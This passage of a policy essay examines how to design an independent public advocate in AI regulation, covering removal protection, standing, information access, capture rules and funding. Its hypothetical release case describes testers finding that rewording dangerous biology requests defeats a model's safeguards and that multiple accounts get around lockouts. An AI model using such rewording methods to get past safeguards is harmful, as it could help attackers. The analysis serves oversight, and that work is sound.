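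An advocate that only files evidence has a decent argument that its powers count as informative. The argument gets weaker if the advocate can also sue the regulator, although it would be suing for its constituents and not enforcing the law for the government. It gets weaker still if the advocate can force developers to hand over documents, because the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the advocate strong powers and giving its head job security.

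Suppose the White House wants a new AI model released and the advocate has evidence that the model failed its safety tests. If the president can dismiss the head of the advocate's office at will, he can do so before the hearing and appoint a replacement who withdraws the evidence.

On the same day, however, the Court upheld limits on the president's power to remove governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that this exception rests on the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition. An AI advocate has no comparable history.

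Congress could also try placing the advocate's office lower in a department, with a cabinet secretary appointing its head. Supreme Court decisions had allowed Congress to limit the removal of some of these "inferior officers." The Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether those limits survive and whether the president can now fire such officials directly. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. Even if the old decisions survive, the president can still dismiss the secretary, who may not want to risk their job to protect the advocate.

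### The protections that remain

**Placement in Congress.** The Supreme Court has said that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions. A current dispute is testing how much protection this offers. In May 2025, Trump officials tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who advises Congress on copyright as head of the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. They had already removed the librarian of Congress and named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, to that post.

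The D.C. Circuit (2025) concluded that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, probably doesn't exercise substantial executive power and that her removal was probably unlawful. The court voted two to one to let her keep working during her lawsuit, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025). The Supreme Court left that decision in place the day after it ruled on the trade commission, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

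This is encouraging for an advocate in Congress, but it isn't a final ruling. The government argues that the librarian is an executive official whom the president can fire, and that a court could award Perlmutter only back pay, not her job (SCOTUSblog). The justices left the lower courts to work out how the new rulings apply, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). Reid's *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026) noted in early July that the trial judge had asked both sides for further arguments.

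An advocate also has a weaker claim to a place in Congress than an adviser to legislators, because it would spend most of its time arguing before executive agencies. The statute should at least require it to report to Congress on what it learns. Its right to sue would be the most vulnerable part of the design, because the Court has said that the Constitution entrusts lawsuits that enforce the law to the president, not to Congress. An office in Congress is therefore best suited to filing evidence and comments, and someone else may have to bring the appeals.

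Congress could charter the advocate as a nonprofit corporation, give it a grant and let its members or partner organizations choose its board. Congress has chartered private organizations such as the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, which the Supreme Court used as examples of bodies that don't necessarily have executive power. The president can't fire their leaders.

Making the advocate a private corporation may not be enough to protect its independence. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, as a nonprofit corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government anyway and struck down its members' protection against removal. That board could write binding rules and punish accounting firms, which an advocate couldn't do. But the advocate would be harder to distinguish from the board if its charter let federal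 officials pick its directors or gave it power to demand developers' documents. A private advocate would also have to meet the ordinary requirements for bringing a case in federal court.

**State offices.** The ruling interprets the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so state constitutions and statutes still determine whether a governor can fire a state advocate. Most state advocates can already appear before federal agencies. Stein found only two, in Arizona and Vermont, whose laws seemed to bar them. He thinks Congress would do better to fund state advocates than to create another federal one. In 1978, Congress approved $10 million for state consumer offices.

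State advocates for people affected by AI would need new state laws, because utility advocates have no mandate over model safety. States would also face a collective action problem. If Ohio pays an expert to challenge a federal testing rule, people in the other 49 states benefit for free, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act. Federal grants would help, but Congress could withdraw them. Some groups may also be a minority in every state. Stein's example is commercial fishers, who would suffer from looser licensing of hydroelectric dams while most residents want cheap power. People who depend on an unusual accessibility feature in an AI product could be in the same position.

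A statute can require the head of the office to have relevant experience. Georgia, for example, requires a practicing attorney who knows utility proceedings. A president who fires a good advocate would then at least have to find a qualified successor. Congress can't make the requirements so narrow that it is effectively choosing the person. The requirements also can't guarantee loyalty to the public, since a developer's former lawyer might meet all of them.

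Senate confirmation gives legislators another check on who is appointed, but opponents, including industry, can use it to keep the post empty. A vacancy can do serious damage, as it did at the rail office.

**Public reasons for removal.** A law could require the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a written explanation before dismissing the advocate. The president could still dismiss the advocate, but doing so would be more embarrassing, and the office would have time to file whatever was ready. A similar law covers federal inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

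Such a requirement is also less secure than it was. Slaughter's lawyers had argued that Congress could reasonably require the president to follow certain procedures before removing an official, and the Court rejected that argument along with the rest of her case. A president could argue that a mandatory 30-day wait also limits his power. States can adopt the same rule without this problem.

### Keeping industry from capturing the advocate

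Protecting the head of the office from dismissal also protects a bad advocate. Companies that can't get the head dismissed may try to influence the head or the staff instead. Stein notes that companies can promise officials jobs after government more easily than consumer groups can.

States use several rules to prevent this. Nebraska restricts the shares its advocate can own in regulated companies, and Ohio doesn't let its advocate hold another job. Texas excludes registered lobbyists, as well as anyone who works for a utility trade association or whose spouse does. The Texas law on a separate advocate for insurance customers has sections on business interests, lobbying, grounds for removal and prohibited employment (Public.Law's *Office of Public Insurance Counsel*). But the rules vary a lot. In 2011 Nebraska's advocate was a lawyer at a private firm that listed utility rate negotiations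 among its services.

An AI advocate would need stricter rules on owning shares than most utility advocates have, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in stock. Suppose an engineer leaves a developer for the advocate's office and keeps $2 million of its shares. If a rule she is working on would cut the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000. The law should make her sell the shares or stay out of any case that affects the company. The same requirement should cover options and other claims on the company's future value, as well as large holdings in the cloud and chip companies that depend on AI developers, though diversified index funds are a much smaller concern.

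Limits on later employment are harder to get right. Connecticut restricts its advocate from moving to the regulated industry after leaving office. If an AI office banned all its technical staff from working for any developer for several years, it would struggle to hire good people, because developers are the main employers of people with those skills. A sensible compromise would bar the head from working for developers for two years, but bar engineers only from cases they had handled and companies they had recently opposed. The office should also publish a log of its meetings with companies so outsiders can see whom it listens to.

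An outside board can protect the office from political pressure as well as from companies. Ohio's advocate answers to a governing board, and in Kansas the governor appoints a board that then chooses the advocate. Anyone who wants the advocate removed has to persuade several people instead of one. Suppose a board has nine members with staggered six-year terms, three of which end every two years. A new governor who appoints all the replacements, but can't dismiss anyone early, needs four years to appoint a majority.

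A board with staggered terms protects the office's independence only if its members are secure from dismissal. A president could probably dismiss a whole federal board if it exercised executive power, so staggered terms are more useful for a state office or a nonprofit. It also helps to have several people or groups choose the members, such as the attorney general, legislative leaders from both parties, and groups that represent the advocate's constituents. No member should have a financial interest in a developer.

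Some states also let a board set the advocate's agenda. An AI advocate's board could reasonably approve priorities once a year and review how the office had followed them. It shouldn't have to approve individual filings. A board that meets every three months could easily miss a 60-day comment period, and a member friendly to industry could make the office miss the deadline just by asking for more time.

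## Giving the advocate standing, information and a right of appeal

An advocate's office that is safe from political pressure can still lose most of its cases if the law gives it too few rights. It needs the right to appear before the regulator, to see the evidence, and to ask a court to review the decision. A statute that grants one of these rights doesn't automatically grant the others.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. If the advocate can only appear in the proceeding, it has to argue from whatever test figures the developer publishes, and it can do nothing if the regulator ignores its filing. If it can only obtain information, it may know that the figures are misleading but have no proceeding in which to say so, and secrecy rules may stop it from publishing. The right to go to court is the least useful by itself, because judges normally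 review a decision on the record the agency had, and an advocate that couldn't file evidence would have little to base an appeal on.

### Appearing before the regulator

Every public advocate Stein surveyed can file evidence with the agency it appears before. Private groups often can too. In 1966, in *United Church of Christ v. FCC*, a federal appeals court let consumers take part in a broadcasting case so that the regulator would hear from the public. Stein thinks the main obstacles since then have been practical, such as cost. But an AI statute could still exclude everyone except the developer, as the FRONTIER Act does in its emergency hearings, so the statute should name the advocate as a participant.

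In a rulemaking, the advocate has the same rights as anyone else who comments. It can't question the developers' experts, and it generally sees only what the agency puts in the public file. In an adjudication, party status lets it request documents, question witnesses under oath and object to a settlement. But the Administrative Procedure Act requires a trial-type hearing for an individual decision only when another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing." If Congress wants the advocate to be able to question a developer's engineers, it should put those words in the AI statute.

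The advocate also needs a way to start a proceeding. California's utility advocate has one, and the California Public Utilities Commission's *Information Regarding Service* (2024) comes from a case in which the advocate petitioned the commission to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation. This right matters more in AI because there are so few proceedings to join. The regulator must have a deadline for granting the petition or giving reasons for refusing, and the advocate should be able to challenge a refusal.

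Once the advocate's evidence is in the record, the regulator has to address it, because a court can check whether the decision rests on the evidence. The California Court of Appeal's *Southern California Gas Company v. Public Utilities Commission* (2023) lists the grounds on which judges can overturn the state's utility commission, including findings without "substantial evidence" and a decision that the findings don't support. But judges don't reweigh the evidence. If it conflicts and could reasonably support either conclusion, the commission's findings are final. Federal courts show agencies similar deference on technical facts.

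Suppose the advocate's expert reports that a safeguard fails once in 20 attempts, and the developer's expert says it fails once in 1,000. If the regulator explains why it believes the developer, the advocate will probably lose its appeal, even if its expert was right. If nobody answers the advocate's report and the regulator approves the model without mentioning it, the court may well send the decision back to the regulator. The regulator can then reach the same result with a better explanation, so winning in court may gain the advocate only time and a second hearing.

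### What a federal advocate needs to reach a court

Many federal statutes let any person "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's decision challenge it in court. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers’ Compensation Programs, Department of Labor v. Newport News* (1995) shows that this phrase normally doesn't cover a public advocate.

Jackie Harcum, a shipyard worker, hurt his back on the job in 1984. A review board in the Labor Department decided that he was only partially disabled during a period when he was out of work, which reduced his benefits. Harcum didn't appeal, but the Labor Department official who ran the benefits program did, because she thought he should have received more. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that she had no standing to appeal.

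The Court reasoned that the phrase had long covered private people and companies, and that no court had ever applied it to an agency that was pursuing its policy goals and lacked specific authority to appeal. The Administrative Procedure Act uses a similar phrase and excludes agencies from it. Congress has also given agencies this right explicitly in other statutes. For example, the black lung statute makes the Secretary of Labor a party in any proceeding on a claim for benefits, and the workplace safety statute expressly lets the Secretary petition the courts.

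An AI advocate would have a better argument than the Labor Department official had. The Court pointed out that she wasn't the "designated champion of employees" and had to help employers as well, whereas an advocate with a single mandate is a designated champion by law. But it would be foolish to rely on that when a short clause can remove the doubt:

> The Advocate shall be a party to every proceeding under this Act. The Advocate may petition a court of appeals to review any final rule or order, whether or not anyone else does, may intervene in any such case, and may appear through its own attorneys.

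The words "whether or not anyone else does" cover Harcum's situation, in which the person with the most at stake had given up. The power to intervene lets the advocate defend a strict decision when a developer appeals it. The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, so without the last phrase it could be both defending the regulator and deciding whether the advocate may sue.

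A statute can easily let an advocate respond to appeals without letting it bring them. In a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the same Labor Department official could be a respondent in the appeals courts, even though she couldn't always start an appeal herself. An AI advocate in that position could defend good decisions when others appealed them, but it couldn't appeal bad ones.

Congress can also remove the right by accident. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result in 1995, thought the benefits program's officials had lost their right to appeal this way. They had it until 1972, when Congress reorganized the system and used the standard phrase, apparently without noticing that it would exclude them. Anyone who later amends an AI statute should check that the advocate can still appeal.

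### One agency suing another

The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between opposing sides. If the president controls both the advocate and the regulator, a judge may ask why the president can't settle the matter himself. The Supreme Court warned in 1995 that if a policy interest were enough to sue, courts would regularly have to decide disputes within the executive branch.

But it also said that Congress could have given the official a right to appeal without violating the Constitution. That remark is encouraging for an advocate, because the official and the review board were both in the Labor Department, under the same Secretary. The precedents it relied on are less encouraging, because they involved government suits against a school board and a private employer, not another agency.

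The advocate's legal position is strongest when its real opponent is a private company. In 1949 the Supreme Court let the United States sue its own railway regulator over freight charges, because the government was suing as a customer to get its money back and the railroads would have had to pay. If an advocate challenges the approval of a model, the developer has a strong reason to join the case and defend the approval. If it challenges a general rule as too weak, it may have no such opponent unless developers intervene.

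*Trump v. Slaughter* makes all of this less certain, because the president's control over both offices may now be stronger than it was in 1995. A statute should therefore include a fallback that lets the advocate pay for an appeal by a private person or group. The fallback is weaker because the person or group must have suffered a concrete injury or be facing one. A court would probably accept a job applicant whom a model had wrongly rejected, but it might not accept someone whose only complaint was a slightly higher risk of a pandemic. The applicant could also settle, which would end the appeal.

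State courts don't have to follow the federal limits on standing, so a state advocate mainly needs a clear statute. The statute should also make judicial review mandatory. California appeals courts can reject a petition against the utility commission without a full written opinion, and the rejection still binds the parties. According to Downey Brand's *Final Judicial Review Memo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court had issued only two full opinions in 26 years on petitions for review of commission decisions.

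### Obtaining information

California has one of the clearest models for an advocate's information powers. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the office may compel any company the commission regulates to disclose "any information it deems necessary to perform its duties." A commissioner rules in writing on any objections. The office can use this power without an open case, which would be useful for an AI advocate.

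A dispute with Southern California Gas shows how much weaker this power can be in practice. In 2019 a group calling itself a coalition of gas users asked to join a proceeding on cutting carbon emissions from buildings. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, alleged that the gas company had founded and funded the coalition. The advocate wanted to know whether customers were paying for it, so it asked for the company's contracts and later for access to its accounting system, which covered payments to about 2,000 vendors and other parties. The company handed over contracts that customers had helped to fund, but refused to hand over those that only shareholders had paid for. The advocate asked the commission to fine the company $100,000 a day.

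The commission backed the advocate, but in January 2023 the California Court of Appeal ruled for the company on the shareholder records. The court held that the advocate's power was limited to its duties, which were to keep customers' rates low, and that the advocate could protect customers by examining the accounts they paid into. The commission could ask for more because it had wider duties.

The court also accepted that the demand threatened the company's freedom of association under the First Amendment. Three public affairs organizations had declared that disclosure would discourage them from working with the company. The commission's promise to keep the records confidential didn't resolve this, because the organizations objected to the advocate itself seeing them.

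This is a reason to write an AI advocate's information powers as carefully as its mandate. An office that represents people exposed to misuse clearly needs to see a developer's safety tests. It would find it harder to demand records of the developer's payments to friendly campaign groups, even though it might need them to tell whether a group in the proceeding is independent. The regulator could instead require every participant to disclose who funds it, although courts would apply First Amendment limits to that rule too.

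The dispute lasted three and a half years from the first formal request to the ruling. A frontier model could be obsolete by then. An AI statute should require a hearing officer to decide objections within, say, ten days, and should pause the review period for a developer's application while the developer withholds documents.

The statute should also cover companies other than developers. In 2023 California's advocate (Cal Advocates) asked for records from Resource Innovations, a firm running an energy program. A ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission describes how the advocate repeated its request twice, met with the firm and finally asked for an order, arguing that the commission regulated the firm. The advocate also had to argue that it could keep the information confidential. Outside laboratories run some of the tests on frontier models, and cloud companies hold records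 of how customers use the models. Both can refuse the advocate's requests for information if the statute covers only developers.

Most of what the advocate needs will already be in the regulator's files. The simplest rule would give the advocate everything the developer submits in a case, on the same day and without a separate request. The regulator could withhold its internal legal advice.

Trade secrets are a real problem, but courts already deal with them. In commercial lawsuits, a judge can issue a protective order that lets a rival's lawyers and outside experts read confidential documents for use only in that case. The advocate could work under the same kind of order, with a ban on experts who advise competing developers. Developers may still mark too much as secret. The statute should require a reason for each redaction and a public summary of every sealed filing, because the people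 the advocate represents can't judge its work if they can't read any of it.

### Secret test results and the surveillance court

Some test results are dangerous as well as valuable. A record of the exact questions that got a model to help design a virus would be useful to a terrorist, and part of it may be classified. The regulator might then bar anyone outside the government from seeing it.

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, offers a precedent for letting outsiders in. It meets in secret, and normally only the government appears. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much surveillance the court had allowed, Congress required the court's judges to name at least five outsiders who could obtain security clearances, known as amici curiae, or friends of the court. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant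 legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

The arrangement seems to work for handling secrets. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review's *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016), dated February 17, required the clerk to give the amicus a list of documents by February 22. The amicus had to follow the same security procedures as the court's own staff. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* includes technologists from security companies as well as lawyers, and the court added to it in February 2026.

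The outsiders have had much less influence over the decisions. Patel and Koreh (2022), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, reviewed five years of declassified decisions and called the record "mixed at best." The judges appointed nobody in several cases that seemed to raise new legal questions. When they appointed someone, they mostly rejected the civil liberties arguments. They made the government change its practices only when there was overwhelming evidence that it had broken the rules, and the changes were mostly modest. But the judges had to answer the arguments, and some of those answers became public.

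Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the judge decides which materials are relevant to the amicus's work, and the amicus sees classified materials only as far as national security allows. The judge can also communicate with the government without the amicus. If the government wins, only the court can send a legal question up for review.

Congress made the role narrower in 2024. Goitein (2026), who works on surveillance law at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that amici may now address only the issues that the court identifies, which prevents them from raising a problem the judge has missed. For one kind of case, the court must also try to appoint people with experience of both civil liberties and intelligence collection. She expects this to favor former government officials. (That kind of case concerned a program known as Section 702, which expired on June 12, 2026, according to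 the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).)

The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, but its criticisms follow closely from the text of the law, and many legislators have shared them. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give amici better access to materials and a way to ask for an appeal. The wider bill never became law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) was part of a coalition still asking for stronger provisions in June.

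An AI statute could copy the clearances and secure reading rooms but change nearly everything else. The advocate should have a right to take part in every case, so that the regulator can't choose when to face an opponent. It should be able to raise any issue. If the regulator withholds a test result, it should have to give a written reason that a judge can review in private along with the withheld result. The advocate should also be able to appeal under seal.

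The executive branch grants security clearances, so a president who didn't want the advocate to see certain results could refuse to clear its staff. Congress could reduce this risk by also letting the advocate hire from a panel of outside lawyers and engineers who already hold clearances, although the president could revoke those too.

The surveillance law also requires a lawyer designated by the court to review any government application to target an American and give the judge a written analysis of its weaknesses. An AI regulator could use a similar reviewer for results too sensitive for even the advocate to see. This should be a last resort, because the reviewer would advise the regulator rather than represent the public.

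### Settlements that bind the people represented

An advocate with party status can also sign agreements, and these can cost its constituents money, as in the Arkansas case that Stein cites. Arkansas Western Gas had been buying gas from a sister company since 1978, and the same man was chief executive of both. In November 1993 the state's utility commission found that the price broke a law requiring utilities to buy gas as cheaply as possible.

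Within days, two customers, Robert Brandon and Carl Brooks, asked the commission to order refunds for all of the roughly 87,000 customers. Talk Business & Politics' *Court Upholds PSC Ruling* (2001) puts one version of the claim at $210 million. In October 1994 the attorney general, who represented customers in the original case, signed a settlement that changed the contract but gave up refunds for costs before July of that year.

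In *Brandon & Brooks v. Ar Western Gas* (Roaf, 2001), the court upheld the commission's decision that a settlement signed by the Arkansas attorney general barred two men's claim. By statute, the attorney general represents all classes of utility customers in the state. The settlement barred the claim even though the men had filed their complaint eleven months before he signed and had never joined the case he was settling.

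The attorney general may have made a reasonable bargain. The commission found that he had studied the facts thoroughly and made an informed decision to settle. But most customers had no practical chance to object to losing their refunds. So besides keeping private claims out of its settlements, an AI advocate should have to publish the proposed terms, state plainly what its constituents would give up, and take objections for 30 days before signing.

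Allowing time for objections can change the result. Arkansas Business reported that a later attorney general, Tim Griffin, backed a settlement that would have raised Summit Utilities' gas bills by more than 23.4%, then called for new negotiations after legislators protested. His reversal may have been good for customers, but it also shows that an elected advocate's position can depend on who objects most strongly.

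An advocate also needs the right to challenge settlements that it refuses to sign. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *AG office cool to $9M utility rate rise* describes a case in which five of the six other participants had accepted an increase of about $9 million a year. The attorney general's office was the only one that had not. In another Arkansas case, before Judge Bird, the office appealed after the commission approved a settlement proposed by the gas company and the commission's staff. If the office couldn't have appealed, the other parties would have had less reason to take its objections seriously.

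### A release case from notice to appeal

No American regulator approves the release of AI models, so this example uses a hypothetical statute that gives a federal regulator 120 days to approve or refuse a release after a hearing on the record. The advocate is a party, has access to test results and can appeal. An approval takes effect after 14 days.

On March 1, 2028, a developer applies to release a model that is very good at biology. In its public summary, the developer reports that the safeguards failed on ten of the 10,000 dangerous requests testers made. The regulator publishes a notice the same day, which makes the decision due on June 29.

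On March 8, the advocate files a notice that it will take part. A charity for patients who want new treatments has its own lawyer, so the advocate chooses to represent people whom misuse of the model could harm. It requests the full test records and access to a test version of the model, though staying out or filing a short comment would have cost less.

On March 22, the developer objects that the records contain trade secrets and instructions that could help attackers. A week later, the hearing officer lets two cleared lawyers and one engineer from the advocate's office read the records on the regulator's computers.

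In April, the engineer notices that the testers made each of the 10,000 requests only once. In a smaller experiment, which the public summary left out, they tried up to 50 different wordings of each of 400 dangerous requests. At least one wording worked for 20 of the 400 requests (5%). A determined attacker would be more likely to try many wordings than to stop after one.

**May 3.** The advocate files an expert report in two versions, a sealed one for the regulator and a public one that omits the wordings. The advocate can ask for a refusal, a delay for better safeguards, or release to verified researchers only. It asks for release to verified researchers, with new tests before a wider release, because this would let some medical research begin.

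**May 17.** The developer replies that it locks an account after five refused requests, so nobody would get 50 attempts. This is a good answer, but the advocate needs to test it. At the hearing on May 24, the advocate's lawyer asks the developer's witness whether one person can open several accounts. The witness says yes and admits that nobody has tested the lock against a person using more than one.

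**June 5.** The developer offers to settle by switching off the model's most advanced biology features for six months if the advocate withdraws its objection. The advocate offers to sign if the developer also repeats the second experiment before switching the features back on. The developer declines, and the case continues.

**June 29.** The regulator approves an unrestricted release. Its order relies on the figure of one in 1,000 and doesn't mention the second experiment.

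The advocate can accept the decision, ask the regulator to reconsider or go to court. Reconsideration is cheaper, but the regulator has no deadline for ruling on the request and might not do so before the approval takes effect on July 13. On July 3, the advocate asks a federal appeals court to review the order and to suspend it during the review.

To get a suspension, the advocate must show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause irreversible harm. The court also weighs the harm to others. The advocate's case is strongest if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, because the developer can't get them back. On July 12 the court suspends the approval.

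On November 14 the court sends the decision back because the regulator ignored important evidence. If the regulator had explained in its order why account locks made the second experiment irrelevant, the advocate would probably have lost. The regulator must now consider the experiment but may approve the model again, perhaps on the condition that each user verifies their identity. Meanwhile, the patients have waited four months longer, and whether that was worthwhile depends on what the new tests find.

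### The same case without the test results

Now suppose the statute gives the advocate party status and a right of appeal but no access to the tests. The advocate files its notice on March 8 as before. The developer objects to the request for records, and the hearing officer agrees.

The advocate's engineer can still use the public success rate to estimate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The hidden experiment produced almost exactly the same result. The advocate files this calculation on May 3.

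The developer replies that attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that refuses one wording of a request will usually refuse the others. The engineer can't tell whether this is true of the model. An experiment in the regulator's files would settle the question, but the advocate doesn't know it exists. At the hearing, the advocate's lawyer can ask whether anyone tested repeated attempts, and a witness under oath would have to answer truthfully. If the lawyer doesn't think to ask, or the hearing officer rules that the answer is confidential, the advocate can't use the experiment in its argument.

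On June 29 the regulator approves the release, saying it found the developer's account of the safeguards more convincing than a calculation based on an assumption. The advocate can still appeal, but a court that defers to regulators on disputed facts will probably uphold the order. The advocate's better argument is that the hearing officer was wrong to withhold the records, but judges are often reluctant to overrule officials on security, and the court may never learn how much the records mattered.

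The advocate would do better to spend its effort before the decision. It could give the regulator written questions for the developer, such as how many times testers repeated each request, and ask that the answers go into the record. It could also propose that an independent laboratory repeat the tests and publish only the failure rate. The regulator could refuse both requests, but it would have to explain why, and the refusals would give the advocate something more specific to challenge in court.

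## Funding and staffing the office

The advocate in the release case could go to court because its engineer had read the test records and noticed what the public summary left out. Employing such an engineer for a year could cost more than 40% of what Texas budgets for its insurance advocate's entire office. A legislature that wants an advocate with this expertise has to decide how large the office should be, who pays for it and who can cut off its funding.

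### What existing offices cost

California's Public Advocates Office is one of the largest of its kind. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 183 authorized positions and a budget of $54.9 million for 2025–26. The office took part in 160 proceedings in 2025, so its budget averages about $340,000 for each. In many of them, no other party represented only customers.

Texas has a much smaller office for insurance customers. The Office of Public Insurance Counsel's *Operating Budget For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) provides $2.3 million and 19 positions. The staff review insurers' prices and policy wording and can take part in price hearings. But the office also counts consumer education among its most important duties, so part of the money pays for things like shopping guides.

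Australia's energy ministers set up a company, Energy Consumers Australia, to speak for households and small businesses. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that it had 23 staff, made 48 submissions to governments and energy market bodies, and approved A$2.13 million in new grants. CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026), a summary of public records, puts the company's 2023 revenue at A$8.7 million, with only A$25,000 from government. Most of the rest comes from a levy on the energy industry. The revenue equals about 65 Australian cents for each of the 13.4 million households and small businesses the company represents.

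| Office | Budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Advocates Office, California | $54.9 million (2025–26) | 183 positions | A separate account that the legislature allocates each year |
| Office of Consumer Counsel, Connecticut | About $3.1 million (2021 estimate) | 14 positions (2022) | Charges that utility customers pay |
| Office of Public Insurance Counsel, Texas | $2.3 million (2026) | 19 positions | General state revenue |
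| Energy Consumers Australia | A$8.7 million (2023 revenue) | 23 staff (2024–25) | A levy on the energy industry |

These offices face much larger companies. Southern California Edison asked for $10.48 billion in revenue for 2025, about 190 times the annual budget of the office that checked the request. The commission allowed an increase of $819 million instead of the $1.9 billion the company wanted. The office credits its own analysis for the reduction, but commissions often trim such requests anyway.

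The best comparison of spending on proceedings, rather than revenue, is still from 1976, when the airlines' outside lawyers alone cost about 13 times the passengers' advocate's budget. American electric utilities now report their spending on regulatory cases to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission every year. AI developers disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, but not what they spend on lawyers and experts in proceedings. An AI statute could require them to report that too, so that legislators could compare it with the advocate's budget.

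### Who can cut the money

| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature | At the next budget | The office has to keep legislators and budget officials happy |
| Levy that the legislature releases each year | The legislature | At the next budget | Taxpayers are spared, but the office is hardly more independent |
| Standing levy | The legislature, by changing the law | As long as it takes to pass a bill | The office can survive a hostile budget committee |
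| Share of the regulator's budget | The regulator, unless the law fixes the share | Within months | The office depends on the agency it criticizes |
| Voluntary contributions | Members and donors | At any time | The office is free of government but has to pick causes that raise money |

Appropriations and standing levies differ most when Congress does nothing. An office funded by appropriations closes if Congress doesn't vote it money, which is roughly how the second rail advocate ended. An office funded by a standing levy keeps operating until Congress passes a law to stop it, and the president may veto that law.

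Many levies don't give this protection, because officials can hold down an office's budget even when that would save taxpayers nothing. California keeps its advocate's money in a separate account, but the legislature still allocates it every year and the state's Department of Finance has to approve the budget. New Zealand's electricity regulator, the Electricity Authority, also has to ask the government for its money each year, although companies fund it through a levy that makes up about 0.5% of a typical household bill, according to its *2026/27 Levy-funded appropriations*. The Authority's *Building trust and confidence* reports that the 2026 budget raised its funding by a net NZ$0.3 million, or about 0.25%, to NZ$120 million. The regulator has to absorb its other rising costs.

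Congress has provided standing funding before, by letting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment. An AI statute should send the levy to the advocate automatically, so that a head who opposes the office's work can't cut off its funding by not requesting it.

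An appropriation can also come with work unrelated to advocacy. In August 2024 the governor of Texas gave the state's insurance advocate a program that oversees certificates shielding hospital mergers from antitrust law. The health agency that had been running the program had a potential conflict of interest. The Legislative Budget Board's *Summary of Budget Recommendations* (2025) proposed $400,000 over two years and one and a half extra positions for the work. The money may cover the cost, but the office now supervises hospitals as well as representing insurance customers, which blurs its single mandate. A statute can prevent this by limiting the levy to work in proceedings that affect the advocate's constituency.

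Funding the advocate from a share of the regulator's budget is convenient because it requires no new tax. If the regulator sets the share, however, it can reduce the advocate's funding as punishment for a successful appeal. The law could remove that discretion by fixing the share at, say, 5%. But the advocate would gain whenever the regulator's budget grew, and might hesitate to argue that the regulator was wasting money. The advocate would also lose staff whenever legislators cut the regulator's budget, even if the regulator dropped inspections and held just as many proceedings.

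Who pays a levy also matters. If five developers paid equally, each would supply a fifth of the advocate's money and would have a strong reason to lobby over the rate. Thomas proposes funding his self-regulatory organization with a levy on computing power, partly to weaken any one developer's influence. The levy would also reach foreign and open-weight models that run on American hardware. The same levy could fund an advocate, but it would dilute developers' influence less than it seems to, because some of the largest computing providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models, and others have invested heavily in developers.

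### Voluntary money and the 1986 ruling

An advocate with a budget of $16 million a year and annual dues of $25 would need 640,000 members. If finding and keeping each member cost $10 a year, it would need more than a million. An office funded by voluntary membership therefore depends on a cheap way to reach people.

In the 1980s, California's utilities commission let a consumer group raise money through a utility's billing envelopes. Pacific Gas and Electric had sent a newsletter with its bills for 62 years, mixing recipes and energy-saving tips with political editorials. In 1980 the group, Toward Utility Rate Normalization (TURN), asked the commission to stop the editorials, because it thought customers shouldn't have to pay for the company's politics. The commission instead decided that customers owned the "extra space" in the envelope, meaning the weight that could be added to the bill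 and required notices without raising the postage. It let TURN use that space four times a year for two years to raise money and make its case to more than three million customers. TURN had to state that its messages weren't the company's, but could otherwise write what it liked.

The company appealed, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* the Supreme Court ruled for it five to three. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for four of the five. He objected that the commission had chosen TURN because it opposed the company, so the order favored one viewpoint. He also thought the company would feel pressure to answer whatever TURN wrote. He considered the ownership of the leftover space irrelevant because the company owned the envelope and its name was on it.

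Justice Thurgood Marshall cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He wrote that the state had subsidized another speaker by taking space that the company would have used for its own speech. Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that a corporation has no conscience for the Constitution to protect. Justice John Paul Stevens saw little difference between TURN's appeals and other messages that the law makes companies carry.

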